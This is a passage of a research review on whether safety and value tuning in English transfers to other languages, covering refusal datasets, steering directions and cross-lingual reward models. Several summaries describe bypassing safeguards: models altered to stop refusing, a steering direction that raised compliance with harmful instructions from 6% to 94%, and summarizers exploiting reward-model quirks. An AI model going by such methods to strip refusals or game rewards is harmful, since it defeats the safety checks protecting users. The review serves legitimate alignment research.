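The earlier predictor worked for the two Gemma models but not for Llama or Aya, and the relationship was reversed for Aya Expanse. Web share did better but failed for both Aya models, whose developers deliberately trained them on 23 languages. The change did not correlate significantly with a language's grammatical similarity to English, its family or its geography in any model.

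In their replication, Neplenbroek and colleagues measured the average similarity between translations, whereas Li and colleagues had measured how often a translation's nearest English sentence was the correct one. If all Korean representations differ from English ones by the same shift, every translation's nearest English sentence could still be the correct one, even with low average similarity. Li and colleagues' measure might then predict transfer where average similarity does not.

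The evidence for web share is also weaker than its reported significance suggests. Neplenbroek and colleagues report that correlations with web share are significant at the 1% level for every model except the Aya ones. With one data point for each of the 16 non-English languages, a correlation would need to be around 0.6 to reach that level. They presumably used several data points per language, which would make the result look more certain than 16 languages can justify.

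Newer work still supports the idea that shared representations matter. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that models started out safer in languages that share more internal pathways with high-resource languages (those with plenty of training text), and that disabling these pathways reduced safety more in those languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the model's internal patterns for safety in English, though this evidence is correlational. Both the amount of text and the similarity of representations probably matter, since a model needs enough text in a language to represent it well.

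### Refusing harmful requests in 12 European languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested whether English-only tuning is enough to make models refuse harmful requests in other languages. They built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal as the preferred answer and a compliant reply as the rejected one. They used DPO to retrain versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that other developers had altered to stop refusing.

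The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on 1,400 new requests per language. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The low-resource ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which still have far more text than most of the world's languages.

| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
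|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

In the 70B model, English-only tuning removed most unsafe answers in every language but left 9.1% in the low-resource ones, compared with 0.8% after training on all 12 languages. Slovenian had the largest gap, at 19.8% versus 1.5%.

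The effect of English-only training looks more uneven in log-odds than in percentage points. The average rate of unsafe answers fell from 64.4% to 1.4% in the five high-resource languages other than English, and from 68.7% to 9.1% in the low-resource languages. These drops are similar in percentage points, at 63 and 60. In log-odds they are about 4.9 and 3.1, which makes the effect more than a third weaker in the low-resource languages. After training, users of those languages would receive unsafe answers more than six times as often as users of the high-resource ones.

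The 12-language dataset had 12 times as many pairs as the English one, so its advantage may come partly from the extra training. A 12-language dataset the same size as the English one would show how much the languages themselves matter.

For the 8B model, however, English-only tuning left fewer unsafe answers in the low-resource languages than the 12-language mix did (3.3% against 6.0%). Krasnodębska and colleagues' figures show the mix doing best only for the 70B model, but they write that it did best for both. NASK, the Polish research institute where two of them work, repeats the claim on the project's website.

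They also tuned the 8B model on each language separately, using equal amounts of data. In seven of the 11 other languages, including Latvian and Lithuanian, training on English produced fewer unsafe answers than training on the test language. Transfer was much weaker in the opposite direction. After English training, 6.2% of answers in Latvian were unsafe, while after Latvian training, 35.0% of answers in English were unsafe.

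This asymmetry fits Weeber and colleagues' suggestion that English acts as a dominant "first language" inside these models. But the training data also differed in quality. In a manual check of 100 examples per language, the reviewer judged 93 of the rejected English answers dangerous but only 63 of the Latvian ones, so the Latvian pairs may have given a weaker signal. Quality can't be the whole explanation, since the figure for French was also 63, and French data transferred well.

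The starting models may make transfer look easier than it usually is. Llama 3.1 had learned to refuse in several languages before developers removed that behaviour. English tuning may therefore have partly restored it, which could be easier than teaching it for the first time.

### Answers in the wrong language

The 8B model had a low rate of unsafe answers, but tuning made it less likely to reply in the language of the prompt. In the low-resource languages, it did so 84% of the time before tuning, 47% after English-only tuning, and 70% after training on all 12 languages. In Slovak, the rate fell from 74% to 23% after English-only tuning.

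These replies also make it harder to measure transfer. The English-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 3.6% of the Slovak requests. Depending on how many of those answers were in Slovak, between 0 and about 16% of its Slovak answers were unsafe. Even 16% is far below the starting rate of 62%, so some transfer probably occurred in Slovak, but the 3.6% rate could greatly overstate how much. Krasnodębska and colleagues note that forcing smaller models to keep to the user's language can make them less safe.

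Training on German data alone also caused language loss in the 8B model. It answered German requests in German only 17% of the time, even though the preferred answers in its training data were German. The 70B model almost always answered in the user's language, whichever dataset it was trained on. Language loss is therefore a serious risk for small models, but English tuning does not always cause it.

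Neplenbroek and colleagues measured language consistency on ordinary sentences with no toxic content, so their test shows whether the loss extends to everyday use. DPO against toxicity reduced Llama 3.1's language consistency. The Aya models kept to the right language but became less fluent. SFT on Panda sharply reduced language consistency and made the models worse at answering questions. In their experiments, whenever an improvement transferred to other languages, at least one measure of writing ability declined.

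Multiple-choice tests can miss this damage. On one such test of general knowledge, the retrained RefusEU models scored almost the same as before. But on short writing tasks in the low-resource languages, where an AI judge rated how well the 8B model completed each task, its average score fell from 2.05 out of 5 to 1.14 after English-only tuning and to 1.71 after training on all 12 languages. The test used only 50 prompts per language, and the model did poorly even before tuning.

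### Languages with less pretraining text

Hausa, Yoruba and Javanese are less well covered than Latvian and Slovenian. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that safety training generally transfers less well to low-resource languages. Most of the studies attribute this to a lack of pretraining text. A related problem is that tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, often split words in these languages into many fragments, which makes the words' meaning harder for a model to represent.

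The review concludes that better safety training brings only small gains when the base model barely knows the language. Training a finished model on a new language can also weaken its safety behaviour, even if the new data are harmless.

Adding a few more languages to the preference data may not solve this. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, tuned Qwen 3 8B with DPO on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Among languages not in the training data, the rate of unsafe answers on one test fell from 14.0% to 8.9% in Italian, stayed at 94.9% in Swahili and rose from 19.7% to 23.2% in Javanese. On a second test, the Javanese rate fell by one percentage point, so the rise on the first may be noise.

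The Swahili result is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks. The Italian improvement is about 0.5 in log-odds. An equal improvement in Swahili would have lowered the rate only to about 92%, a change that would be hard to detect. The result does show that this tuning left Swahili speakers with almost no protection.

Most tests also leave out culture-specific harms. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a model that told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people. A translated English test would be unlikely to include those products. Li and colleagues did not analyse how far English tuning reduced culture-specific toxicity, so transfer may look more complete than local users would find it.

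### How far these results apply to value stances

The findings about language loss also apply to stance experiments, since a small model that switches to English on harmful requests or ordinary sentences may well do the same on questions about abortion. Neplenbroek and colleagues excluded such switches from their toxicity scores by counting only replies in the prompt's language.

Averages can mislead in stance experiments too, because a single figure for 17 languages can hide weak transfer to Hindi or Korean.

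Stances may transfer unevenly in the same way, but this is less certain. If DPO changes stances through representations that languages share, transfer should be weaker to languages with little pretraining text. The nearly uniform shifts in the manifesto experiment don't contradict this, because all five of its languages have plenty of pretraining text.

Refusals may also transfer more easily than stances. A model can refuse requests about fraud and weapons in much the same way, so it can learn one general rule. Toxic text often contains recognisable words, and Li and colleagues found 36 individual neurons in mGPT that promote such words in many languages. To take a stance on immigration, a model has to recognise which side each answer supports. The mGPT neurons are therefore weak evidence of how a model stores its opinions on immigration.

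The most important difference is what counts as success. Annotators in most cultures would agree that a model shouldn't insult people or help with a violent crime, so a higher rate of unsafe answers in Slovenian is a defect that developers should fix. They don't agree in this way about abortion, so if English tuning changed a model's stance less in Polish than in French, that alone would not show that the Polish stance needed correcting.

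Adding Slovenian refusals to the training data worked for the 70B model, and these refusals train the model towards the same goal as English ones. Adding Slovenian data on values could change the goal, because Slovenian speakers' judgments about abortion, for example, might favour different answers from English speakers'.

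## Value representations shared between languages

Preference tuning in English can also shift a model's stances in German. The leading explanation is that the model represents a value partly as a direction in its internal activations, and that several languages share this direction. On this account, English tuning changes how the model uses the direction, which shifts the stance in every language that shares it. The evidence for shared directions is fairly good and comes mostly from steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations of a running model. But nobody seems to have shown that preference tuning shifts stances through these directions.

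### Finding a direction and adding it

Suppose a researcher wants the direction for support of the death penalty. They collect $N$ pairs of texts, one arguing for it and one against, run them through the model, and record the hidden state of each text's last token, the list of numbers that represents it in a given layer. The direction is the average difference between the supporting texts ($\mathbf{r}_{i+}$) and the opposing ones ($\mathbf{r}_{i-}$):

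$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\mathbf{r}_{i+}-\mathbf{r}_{i-})$$

Differences that vary from pair to pair mostly cancel out, while the difference in stance and any other consistent difference add up. For example, if all the supporting texts are angrier than their counterparts, $\mathbf{v}$ is partly a direction for anger.

The researcher can test $\mathbf{v}$ on new pairs by taking its dot product with each text's hidden state. A pair is classified correctly if the supporting text has the higher dot product, and guessing would be correct half the time. Testing an English direction on Hindi pairs shows whether it works across languages. The researcher can also compute a separate Hindi direction and measure the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

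However, a model can tell arguments for the death penalty from arguments against it without favouring either. Steering tests whether the direction affects its answers. The researcher adds a multiple $s$ of the direction to the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ while the model is working:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + s\,\mathbf{v}$$

If the English direction makes Hindi answers more supportive and a random direction of the same length does not, the Hindi answers depend on something the English direction changes.

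A simplified calculation connects this to the earlier equations for tuning. Assume that the log-odds of agreeing in language $\ell$ are $\mathbf{w}_\ell\cdot\mathbf{h}$ plus a constant, where $\mathbf{w}_\ell$ describes how the later layers turn the hidden state into an answer in that language. Steering then adds a push of

$$k_\ell = s\,(\mathbf{w}_\ell\cdot\mathbf{v})$$

If English and Hindi have the same $\mathbf{w}$, tuning shifts their log-odds by the same amount, so any starting gap remains. If Hindi answers respond half as strongly to the direction, their log-odds shift half as much. Transfer can therefore be uneven, or leave an existing gap in place, even when the languages share a direction.

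### Seven values in 16 languages

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, were the first to look for value directions in many languages. They covered commonsense morality, deontology (ethics based on duties), utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness, using English datasets machine-translated into 15 languages. They tested nine models, all now old, with 0.56 to 70 billion parameters. The models come from three families: Llama 2 Chat, pretrained mostly on English; Qwen Chat, pretrained on Chinese and English; and BLOOMZ, pretrained on a more balanced mix of languages.

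Even the smallest model recognised at least 65% of pairs in every language in its pretraining data. The largest BLOOMZ model exceeded 81% in 10 of 12 languages. These figures are averages over the seven values at whichever layer scored best, and choosing the layer this way slightly inflates them.

The directions were less similar between languages with very different amounts of pretraining text. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose data were about 90% English, the English directions differed from those of the other languages, which resembled one another. In BLOOMZ, the directions for Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, the languages with the least text, differed from the rest.

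In Llama 2 and Qwen, a direction from a high-resource language often detected a value in a low-resource language at least as well as that language's own direction did. Directions from low-resource languages did this less often for high-resource languages. The refusal experiments showed a similar asymmetry, with English training working far better in Latvian than Latvian training did in English.

Xu and colleagues found that related languages had more similar directions, but only when they grouped languages by amount of pretraining text. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the correlation between family relatedness and similarity of directions was 0.77 within these groups and −0.04 without the grouping. Neplenbroek and colleagues found no role for language family in the toxicity experiments, but differences in the amount of text might also have hidden one there.

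The steering test covered only harmfulness, and only in Llama 2 Chat. Xu and colleagues used the harmfulness direction to make the models follow harmful instructions that they normally refused. In the 7-billion-parameter model, average compliance in the 11 languages other than English rose from 6% to 94% with the English direction, and to 97% with each language's own direction. The English direction's strength and layers were tuned on English alone. This is strong evidence that the languages share something that controls refusal, but refusing is a simpler behaviour than taking a side on abortion.

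### Chinese value directions in other languages

In March 2026, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* still listed it as an open question whether a moral steering direction from English text would work in another language. That September, *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the 2024 study, reported a similar test that started from Chinese. It covered 12 values that match China's official "core socialist values", including patriotism, harmony, freedom and the rule of law.

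The researchers had a language model write dilemmas based on topics from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Each dilemma has one option that upholds a value and another that sacrifices it. Reviewers kept 14,400 dilemmas in Chinese, which the team translated into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic. In one, a county governor must decide whether to build tourist resorts that would damage wildlife habitats. The option that upholds "freedom" is to build them, on the grounds that local governments should choose their own path. When asked to rate how closely this option matched its own choice, Mistral 7B gave it 0 out of 4 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian.

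The direction for each value is the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of option. The researchers added it in the half of the layers where those averages were furthest apart. The table shows how often Qwen3 8B chose the option that upheld the value, with changes in percentage points.

| Language | Before steering, all 12 values | Change, all 12 values | Change, rule of law | Change, freedom |
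|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 62.6% | +5.6 | +15.6 | −0.2 |
| English | 62.7% | +7.3 | +8.5 | +3.8 |
| Japanese | 61.7% | +9.3 | +29.2 | +4.6 |
| Russian | 62.2% | +7.9 | +21.7 | +5.6 |

All four languages started at almost the same level, so the changes in points are comparable. The averages are fairly similar, but the effect for the rule of law was more than three times as large in Japanese as in English.

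The effect also depended on the model. A separate rating, apparently rescaled to 0–100, measured how closely the model would follow the value-upholding option. The average gain over the four languages was 8.8 points for Mistral 7B, 8.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.3 for Qwen3 8B and 1.3 for Qwen2.5 32B. A ceiling does not explain Qwen2.5's small gain, because Qwen3 started slightly higher and gained more. The exact figures may be unreliable, because one entry for a competing steering method implies a rating of 106, above the scale's apparent maximum.

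To test transfer, Xu and colleagues took directions computed only from the Chinese dilemmas and applied them in five other languages, including French and Vietnamese. Ratings rose in all five. The researchers conclude that languages partly share their representations of these values.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the model always rates the option that upholds the value, so a direction that made it more agreeable in general would also raise its ratings in every language. The main comparisons are with other steering methods and randomly chosen layers, and a comparison with a random direction of equal length would also be useful. Steering also improved free-text answers on FLAMES, a safety test with no options to agree with, which is some evidence against the agreeableness explanation. But FLAMES is in Chinese, so this result doesn't show that the improvement carries over to other languages.

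### Steering political answers towards neutral

In *Bias Beyond Borders* (January 2026), Nadeem, Seth and colleagues tried to make models less political rather than move them to one side. They steered Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B, both now old, and measured the results with the Political Compass Test in more than 30 languages. A classifier scored each reply from −10 to 10 by its direction and strength. Negative averages indicate left-wing or libertarian answers, and positive averages indicate right-wing or authoritarian answers.

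One method used separate directions for each language. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish between the hidden states of opposing political statements and used its weights as the direction. The method worked unevenly and was weakest in low-resource Asian languages.

Their other method first aligned the languages by rotating each one's hidden states to match the English ones, which leaves the distances between a language's own hidden states unchanged. It then applied a single steering direction to all the languages, steering less when the model's next-token prediction was uncertain. This method reduced political leaning more evenly across languages. The table gives average scores for five of the 32 languages reported.

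| Language | Before | After aligned steering | Share of the score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 2.62 | 0.90 | 34% |
| Thai | 1.36 | 0.46 | 34% |
| German | −0.71 | −0.24 | 34% |
| English | −1.10 | −0.37 | 33% |
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 | 31% |

The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring languages fell from 5.1 to 1.7, mainly because all the scores shrank by about the same proportion. Each score kept its sign and between 31% and 44% of its original size.

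Steering moved Portuguese answers to the right and Zulu answers to the left, although adding a single left–right direction should push all languages the same way. Steering may instead have made answers milder in every language, for example by turning "strongly agree" into "agree", since the score reflects how strong an answer is as well as which side it takes. If so, the result provides little evidence about whether Zulu and Portuguese share a political direction.

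It is also unclear how much the alignment itself contributed, because the aligned method also changed the steering strength. Testing the method at a fixed strength would isolate the effect of alignment. Nadeem and colleagues add that using English as the reference may bring English political assumptions into the other languages.

### Why similar directions do not guarantee transfer

Cosine similarity can mislead as a predictor of transfer, although it can be measured without steering. In *PRISM* (2026), which steered how models call external software tools, Ministral had the most similar directions across five languages, with an average cosine of 0.90, but the smallest steering effects. Using a direction from another language preserved the whole effect in Qwen and about half in Llama, where the behaviour increased by 13.8 points instead of 24.3.

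In Llama, directions from other languages transferred least well to Hindi. They reduced the behaviour by only 5.4 points, while the Hindi direction reduced it by 39.6. These results concern tool use, which is not a value, so results for value stances may differ.

English may be a particularly good source of steering directions. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found that four open models often chose content words in a form close to English before translating them. They also found that English directions steered the topic of a sentence better than directions from the output language.

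### From steering to tuning

Steering a model along a shared direction can change its answers in several languages, but DPO may change them in a different way. Many different parameter changes could make both English and German answers more opposed to immigration. Weeber and colleagues, who found nearly uniform transfer between Western languages, write that their experiments "do not support specific conclusions on the mechanisms".

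There is a theoretical reason to expect a resemblance. *MetaSteer* (2026) starts from the choice between two possible next tokens, $y^+$ and $y^-$. The log-odds of this choice depend linearly on the final hidden state:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^-\mid x)} = \mathbf{h}(x)\cdot(\mathbf{e}_{y^+}-\mathbf{e}_{y^-})$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_y$ is the list of output weights for token $y$. The quickest way to make $y^+$ more likely relative to $y^-$ is to move the hidden state along $\mathbf{e}_{y^+}-\mathbf{e}_{y^-}$. If the change is small enough for a linear approximation, DPO therefore works roughly like steering, adding a fixed direction to the hidden state.

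But this does not explain transfer. The English word "agree" and its Hindi equivalent are different tokens with different output weights, so a direction that favours one does not necessarily favour the other. If the languages share a direction for the stance, it probably lies in layers before those that determine the specific words. The approximation may also fail for strong tuning, such as the DPO runs that moved English stances on abortion by more than 80 points.

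The best evidence from tuning itself concerns toxicity. Li and colleagues found that English DPO made the same neurons less active in all 17 languages, though by different amounts. In *The Hidden Space of Safety*, Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) measured how far apart the hidden states of toxic and harmless sentences were before and after alignment in English, Hindi, Chinese and German. They found large disparities between high- and low-resource languages, but they compared developers' released base and finished models, which doesn't isolate the effect of English tuning.

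### An experiment that could identify the mechanism

Weeber and colleagues suggest comparing a model's activations when it receives the same content in different languages. To learn about transfer, researchers would need to make that comparison before and after tuning in a single language. For the death penalty, with English as the tuning language and Hindi as a test language, the experiment could go as follows:

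1. Before tuning, compute a direction for support of the death penalty from English texts and another from texts written in Hindi. Check by steering that the English direction changes Hindi answers.
2. Tune one copy of the model with DPO on opposed English answers and a second copy on the same pairs with the labels reversed.
3. Give each copy and the original model identical Hindi texts, and record how tuning has shifted the hidden states. The texts must be identical because the models' own answers would differ in wording as well as stance.
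4. Check whether the shift lies along the direction from step 1, and whether it reverses when the labels do.
5. Undo only that part of the shift while the tuned model answers in Hindi, and see whether its stance returns to where it started.

Step 5 matters most, because tuning could move the hidden states along the direction without this being what changes the answers. If $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces the tuned hidden state with

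$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_{\text{after}} - \big[(\mathbf{h}_{\text{after}}-\mathbf{h}_{\text{before}})\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}}\big]\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

Suppose English tuning raised the Hindi log-odds of opposing the death penalty by 2, and this correction reduces the increase to 0.2. The direction would then account for about 90% of the transfer, provided that the same correction along a random direction has little effect. If the increase stays near 2, the transfer depends mostly on something other than this direction.

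Tuning might leave a layer's hidden states unchanged but alter how strongly later layers respond to them. Steering the original and tuned models with the same direction would help detect this, since the tuned model should respond more strongly. The measurements should also cover every layer. Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that value directions were most similar across languages in the middle layers, whereas *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found safety signals mostly in late layers, organised differently in each of three models.

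Researchers can also intervene during training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied why fine-tuning on narrow bad advice makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Before fine-tuning Qwen2.5 14B, Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from the model by contrasting a reckless speaker with a cautious one, then removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. With this intervention, 0.0% of answers to unrelated questions were harmful, compared with 27.7% without it. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference.

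The experiment fine-tuned a single model on examples rather than with DPO, and did not compare languages. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. A study of transfer could have the same problem, because if removing a direction stops English tuning from changing the English stance, there is no change to transfer to Hindi. A study can avoid this by leaving the English training as it is and correcting the activations only when the model answers in Hindi.

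## Reward models used across languages

English preferences can also reach other languages through a reward model. In the manifesto experiment, the tuning data were in English and any change in German was a side effect. A developer could instead tune a model on its own German answers, scored by a reward model trained on English judgments. The tuning then acts on German directly, but the preferences still come from whoever judged the English answers.

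Reward models trained on English are good at telling helpful answers from poor ones in languages with plenty of pretraining text. Nobody seems to have tested whether they rank opposing answers about abortion or the death penalty as speakers of those languages would.

### Three designs and their assumptions

A developer who wants to tune a model in several languages can choose between three designs:

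- One reward model trained on English preferences scores answers in every language. This assumes that the underlying model understands those languages, and that a good English answer would still be good in translation.
- Each language has its own reward model. This requires enough judgments in every language. Native preference data are scarce, so developers often translate English pairs instead and assume that the better answer is still better after translation.
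- One multilingual reward model learns from judgments in many languages. It can rank the same two answers differently in Hindi and English, because it sees which language they are in. But if most of the judgments are English, it may mainly learn English preferences.

The choice matters less when speakers of different languages agree about what makes an answer good. They probably agree more about summaries of news articles than about abortion.

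### Summaries and chat answers

*Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a reward model for one language could improve a model's answers in another. For summarization, the researchers trained separate reward models on human ratings in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and used each one in all six languages. For dialogue, they did the same in English, Spanish and Russian. The models that generated the answers, a 3.7-billion-parameter mT5 and a small PaLM 2, are now old.

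The reward models were used for reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's parameters, and for best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The dialogue experiments relied on best-of-n because reinforcement learning did not work well on the dialogue dataset.

Both methods generally improved on the SFT model, even when the reward model was trained on data in another language. In the best cases, human judges preferred the new answers to the SFT model's more than 70% of the time. English was most often the best source language, and a reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the target language.

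Wu and colleagues suggest that this happens because reward models learn accidental features of their training data. A Spanish reward model might give higher scores to text with certain Spanish words, and a Spanish summarizer could learn to overuse them. An English reward model that did the same with English words would give the summarizer less to exploit. The evidence is slight. A simple formula based on word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores when the reward model and the text were in the same language, and 63% when they were in different languages.

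The reward models were useful despite being not very accurate. They predicted new human judgments only modestly better than guessing, and some of the dialogue models did worse than a rule based on length alone. People also disagree about these judgments, with two raters agreeing only about 63% to 67% of the time in similar tasks.

A weak reward model can still improve summaries because its mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but its mistakes on a moral question may not. If a reward model gives slightly but consistently higher scores to answers against the death penalty, every comparison pushes the model being tuned in that direction.

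Wu and colleagues assume that the quality of an answer doesn't depend on its language. They consider this reasonable for their tasks but expect reward models to transfer less well on culture-specific ones.

### English judgments against translated ones

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, compared an English reward model with separate ones for Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They machine-translated 86,000 preference pairs from five English datasets into the other four languages, then trained reward models on each language's version, starting from Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B.

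The test was a translated version of RewardBench, in which a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. The English-trained models did better on average in all four languages. Hong and colleagues put the advantage at 3% to 4%, but averaging over the languages in their results gives 4.8 percentage points for Llama and 3.2 for Qwen.

For Chinese, the advantage varies greatly between categories. The table gives the percentage of pairs each reward model ranked correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

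| Category | Llama, trained on Chinese translations | Llama, trained on English | Qwen, trained on Chinese translations | Qwen, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 68.7 | 54.7 | 69.8 | 58.7 |
| Harder chat | 59.9 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 67.8 |
| Safety | 81.2 | 82.6 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| Reasoning | 52.6 | 79.3 | 61.3 | 78.2 |
| Average | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

The English-trained models lead in Chinese only because of the reasoning category, which includes mathematics and programming. Without it, they would trail by 2.8 points for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen. Across all four languages, leaving out reasoning reduces the average advantage to 1.7 points for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen. Much of the main result therefore comes from mathematics and programming, which provide little evidence about values.

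On safety, the category closest to values, the English-trained models did better in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.5 points. But safety tests mostly concern behaviour that people in many countries would judge the same way.

The Chinese reward models learned from imperfect machine translations of the same English data, so the experiment also doesn't compare English preferences with Chinese ones. The results suggest that developers shouldn't translate English pairs just to train a reward model, but they don't show how a reward model trained on Chinese speakers' own judgments would perform.

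Hong and colleagues think English training works well because it changes the model's internal representations least. They ran the same passages in five languages through each reward model and measured how similar the hidden states were across languages. After training on English, the similarity stayed closest to that of the original model. After training on Korean translations, the hidden states became most alike, which may have erased distinctions that the reward model needed. This pattern roughly matches the accuracy results, but it comes from only two base models.

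Reward models trained by other developers were also less accurate outside English. ArmoRM, based on Llama 3 8B, ranked 90.4% of pairs correctly in English, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese.

Even so, the English reward models were good enough for tuning. Hong and colleagues used Qwen2.5 7B to generate four answers to each of 10,000 prompts in every language, picked the best and worst with a reward model, and tuned Qwen on these pairs with DPO. The English reward model worked better than the test language's own reward model in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and equally well in Chinese.

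### Why DPO needs only a ranking within each language

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used a reward model trained on English preference data for tuning in more languages, but the reward model's base, Qwen3 8B, is multilingual. The reward model ranked 88.2% of pairs correctly on average across 23 languages on a translated version of RewardBench, so newer reward models may lose less accuracy outside English than ArmoRM did.

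A model first writes 64 answers to the same prompt. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one. The rejected answer is the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average, because earlier work in English found that this produces more useful pairs than rejecting the lowest-scoring answer.

This method doesn't require scores to mean the same thing in every language. Suppose that the reward model's scores in language $\ell$ are a shifted and stretched version of some common score $r$:

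$$R_\ell(x,y) = a_\ell\, r(x,y) + b_\ell, \qquad a_\ell > 0$$

A high $b_\ell$ means that the reward model gives high scores to every answer in that language, and a low $a_\ell$ means that its scores are close together. Neither affects which answer scores highest or which is closest to two standard deviations below the average, so the method selects the same pairs whatever the values of $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. The DPO loss uses only which answer in a pair scored higher, not the scores themselves.

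Reinforcement learning is more sensitive. In the penalised goal that PPO pursues, $b_\ell$ still makes no difference, because it adds the same amount to every answer to a prompt. But $a_\ell$ multiplies the push:

$$k_\ell = \frac{a_\ell\,\big[r(x,a)-r(x,d)\big]}{\beta}$$

If a reward model's scores are half as far apart in Hindi as in English, the training signal in Hindi is half as strong. A reward model could therefore rank every pair of answers identically in both languages and still change stances more in one language than in the other. Some versions of GRPO largely avoid this by dividing each score by the standard deviation of the scores in its group.

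The argument for DPO assumes that both answers in a pair are in the same language. If a model sometimes answers Hindi prompts in English, and the reward model gives higher scores to English, the English answers could become the preferred ones, and DPO would then train the model to switch languages.

The researchers trained models on one language at a time and on seven languages jointly. The joint data seem to include pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers are in different languages, so their scores had to be comparable across languages. The scores were fairly close. For the larger model, average scores differed between languages by at most about 0.9, compared with a standard deviation of about 6 within a language.

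Zhang, Basirat and Elliott studied 14 languages and tuned two models, EuroLLM 9B and a 3-billion-parameter version of Aya. In the seven training languages, Qwen3.6, used as a judge, preferred the jointly tuned EuroLLM's answers to the original's 54% to 58% of the time, and the jointly tuned Aya's 56% to 66% of the time. Separate tuning also improved EuroLLM in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. The gains were smaller with a second judge, Magistral, which slightly preferred the original Aya in English and Danish.

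These results suggest that the reward model ranked answers usefully in most of the languages, but the evidence is partly indirect. Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish were not in the training data, so the small gains in those languages show that tuning transferred but are not evidence that the reward model had ranked answers in them. The researchers didn't check how well the reward model ranked the models' own answers in each language. All 14 languages are European and use the Latin alphabet, so the results may not extend to Hindi or Arabic.

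The two answers in a pair made this way may also express similar values, because both come from the same model. In one example, four sampled answers to a safety-related prompt all refused the request. The highest-scoring one suggested ethical alternatives, while the lower-scoring ones were shorter. DPO on such a pair would teach the model to refuse more helpfully, but not whether to refuse. On a moral question where the 64 answers take different sides, the English-trained reward model's scores could determine which stance the tuning favours.

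### Implicit rewards from an English DPO model

The implicit reward of a model trained with DPO in English can replace a separate reward model. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward to tune a model further in other languages.

They started with a version of Llama 3 8B that had been through SFT and then DPO on UltraFeedback, the English dataset whose pairs mostly have small value gaps. The model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. To score a Spanish answer, the researchers paired it with the English version of the prompt and an instruction to answer only in Spanish. Writing $x'$ for this combined prompt, the score is

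$$R(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x')} - \alpha\,|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the answer and $\alpha$ sets a penalty that discourages long answers. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for another round of DPO, which also included a term for imitating the preferred answer.

After two rounds, the model's average length-adjusted win rate on a multilingual test of instruction following had risen from 12.3% to 18.2%. In a separate experiment on languages with less pretraining text, the unadjusted win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili.

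Using the Spanish prompt instead of the English one also worked in most languages, though less well where the model was weaker. Translating the answers into English before scoring them made results worse in every language except English. Yang and colleagues suspect that translation distorted what the answers meant.

The reward was noisy. Its choices matched GPT-4o's for 71% of English pairs, 69% of French pairs and 61% of Spanish pairs. With only 100 pairs checked per language, the margin of error is nearly 10 points either way, so the Spanish figure is barely distinguishable from chance.

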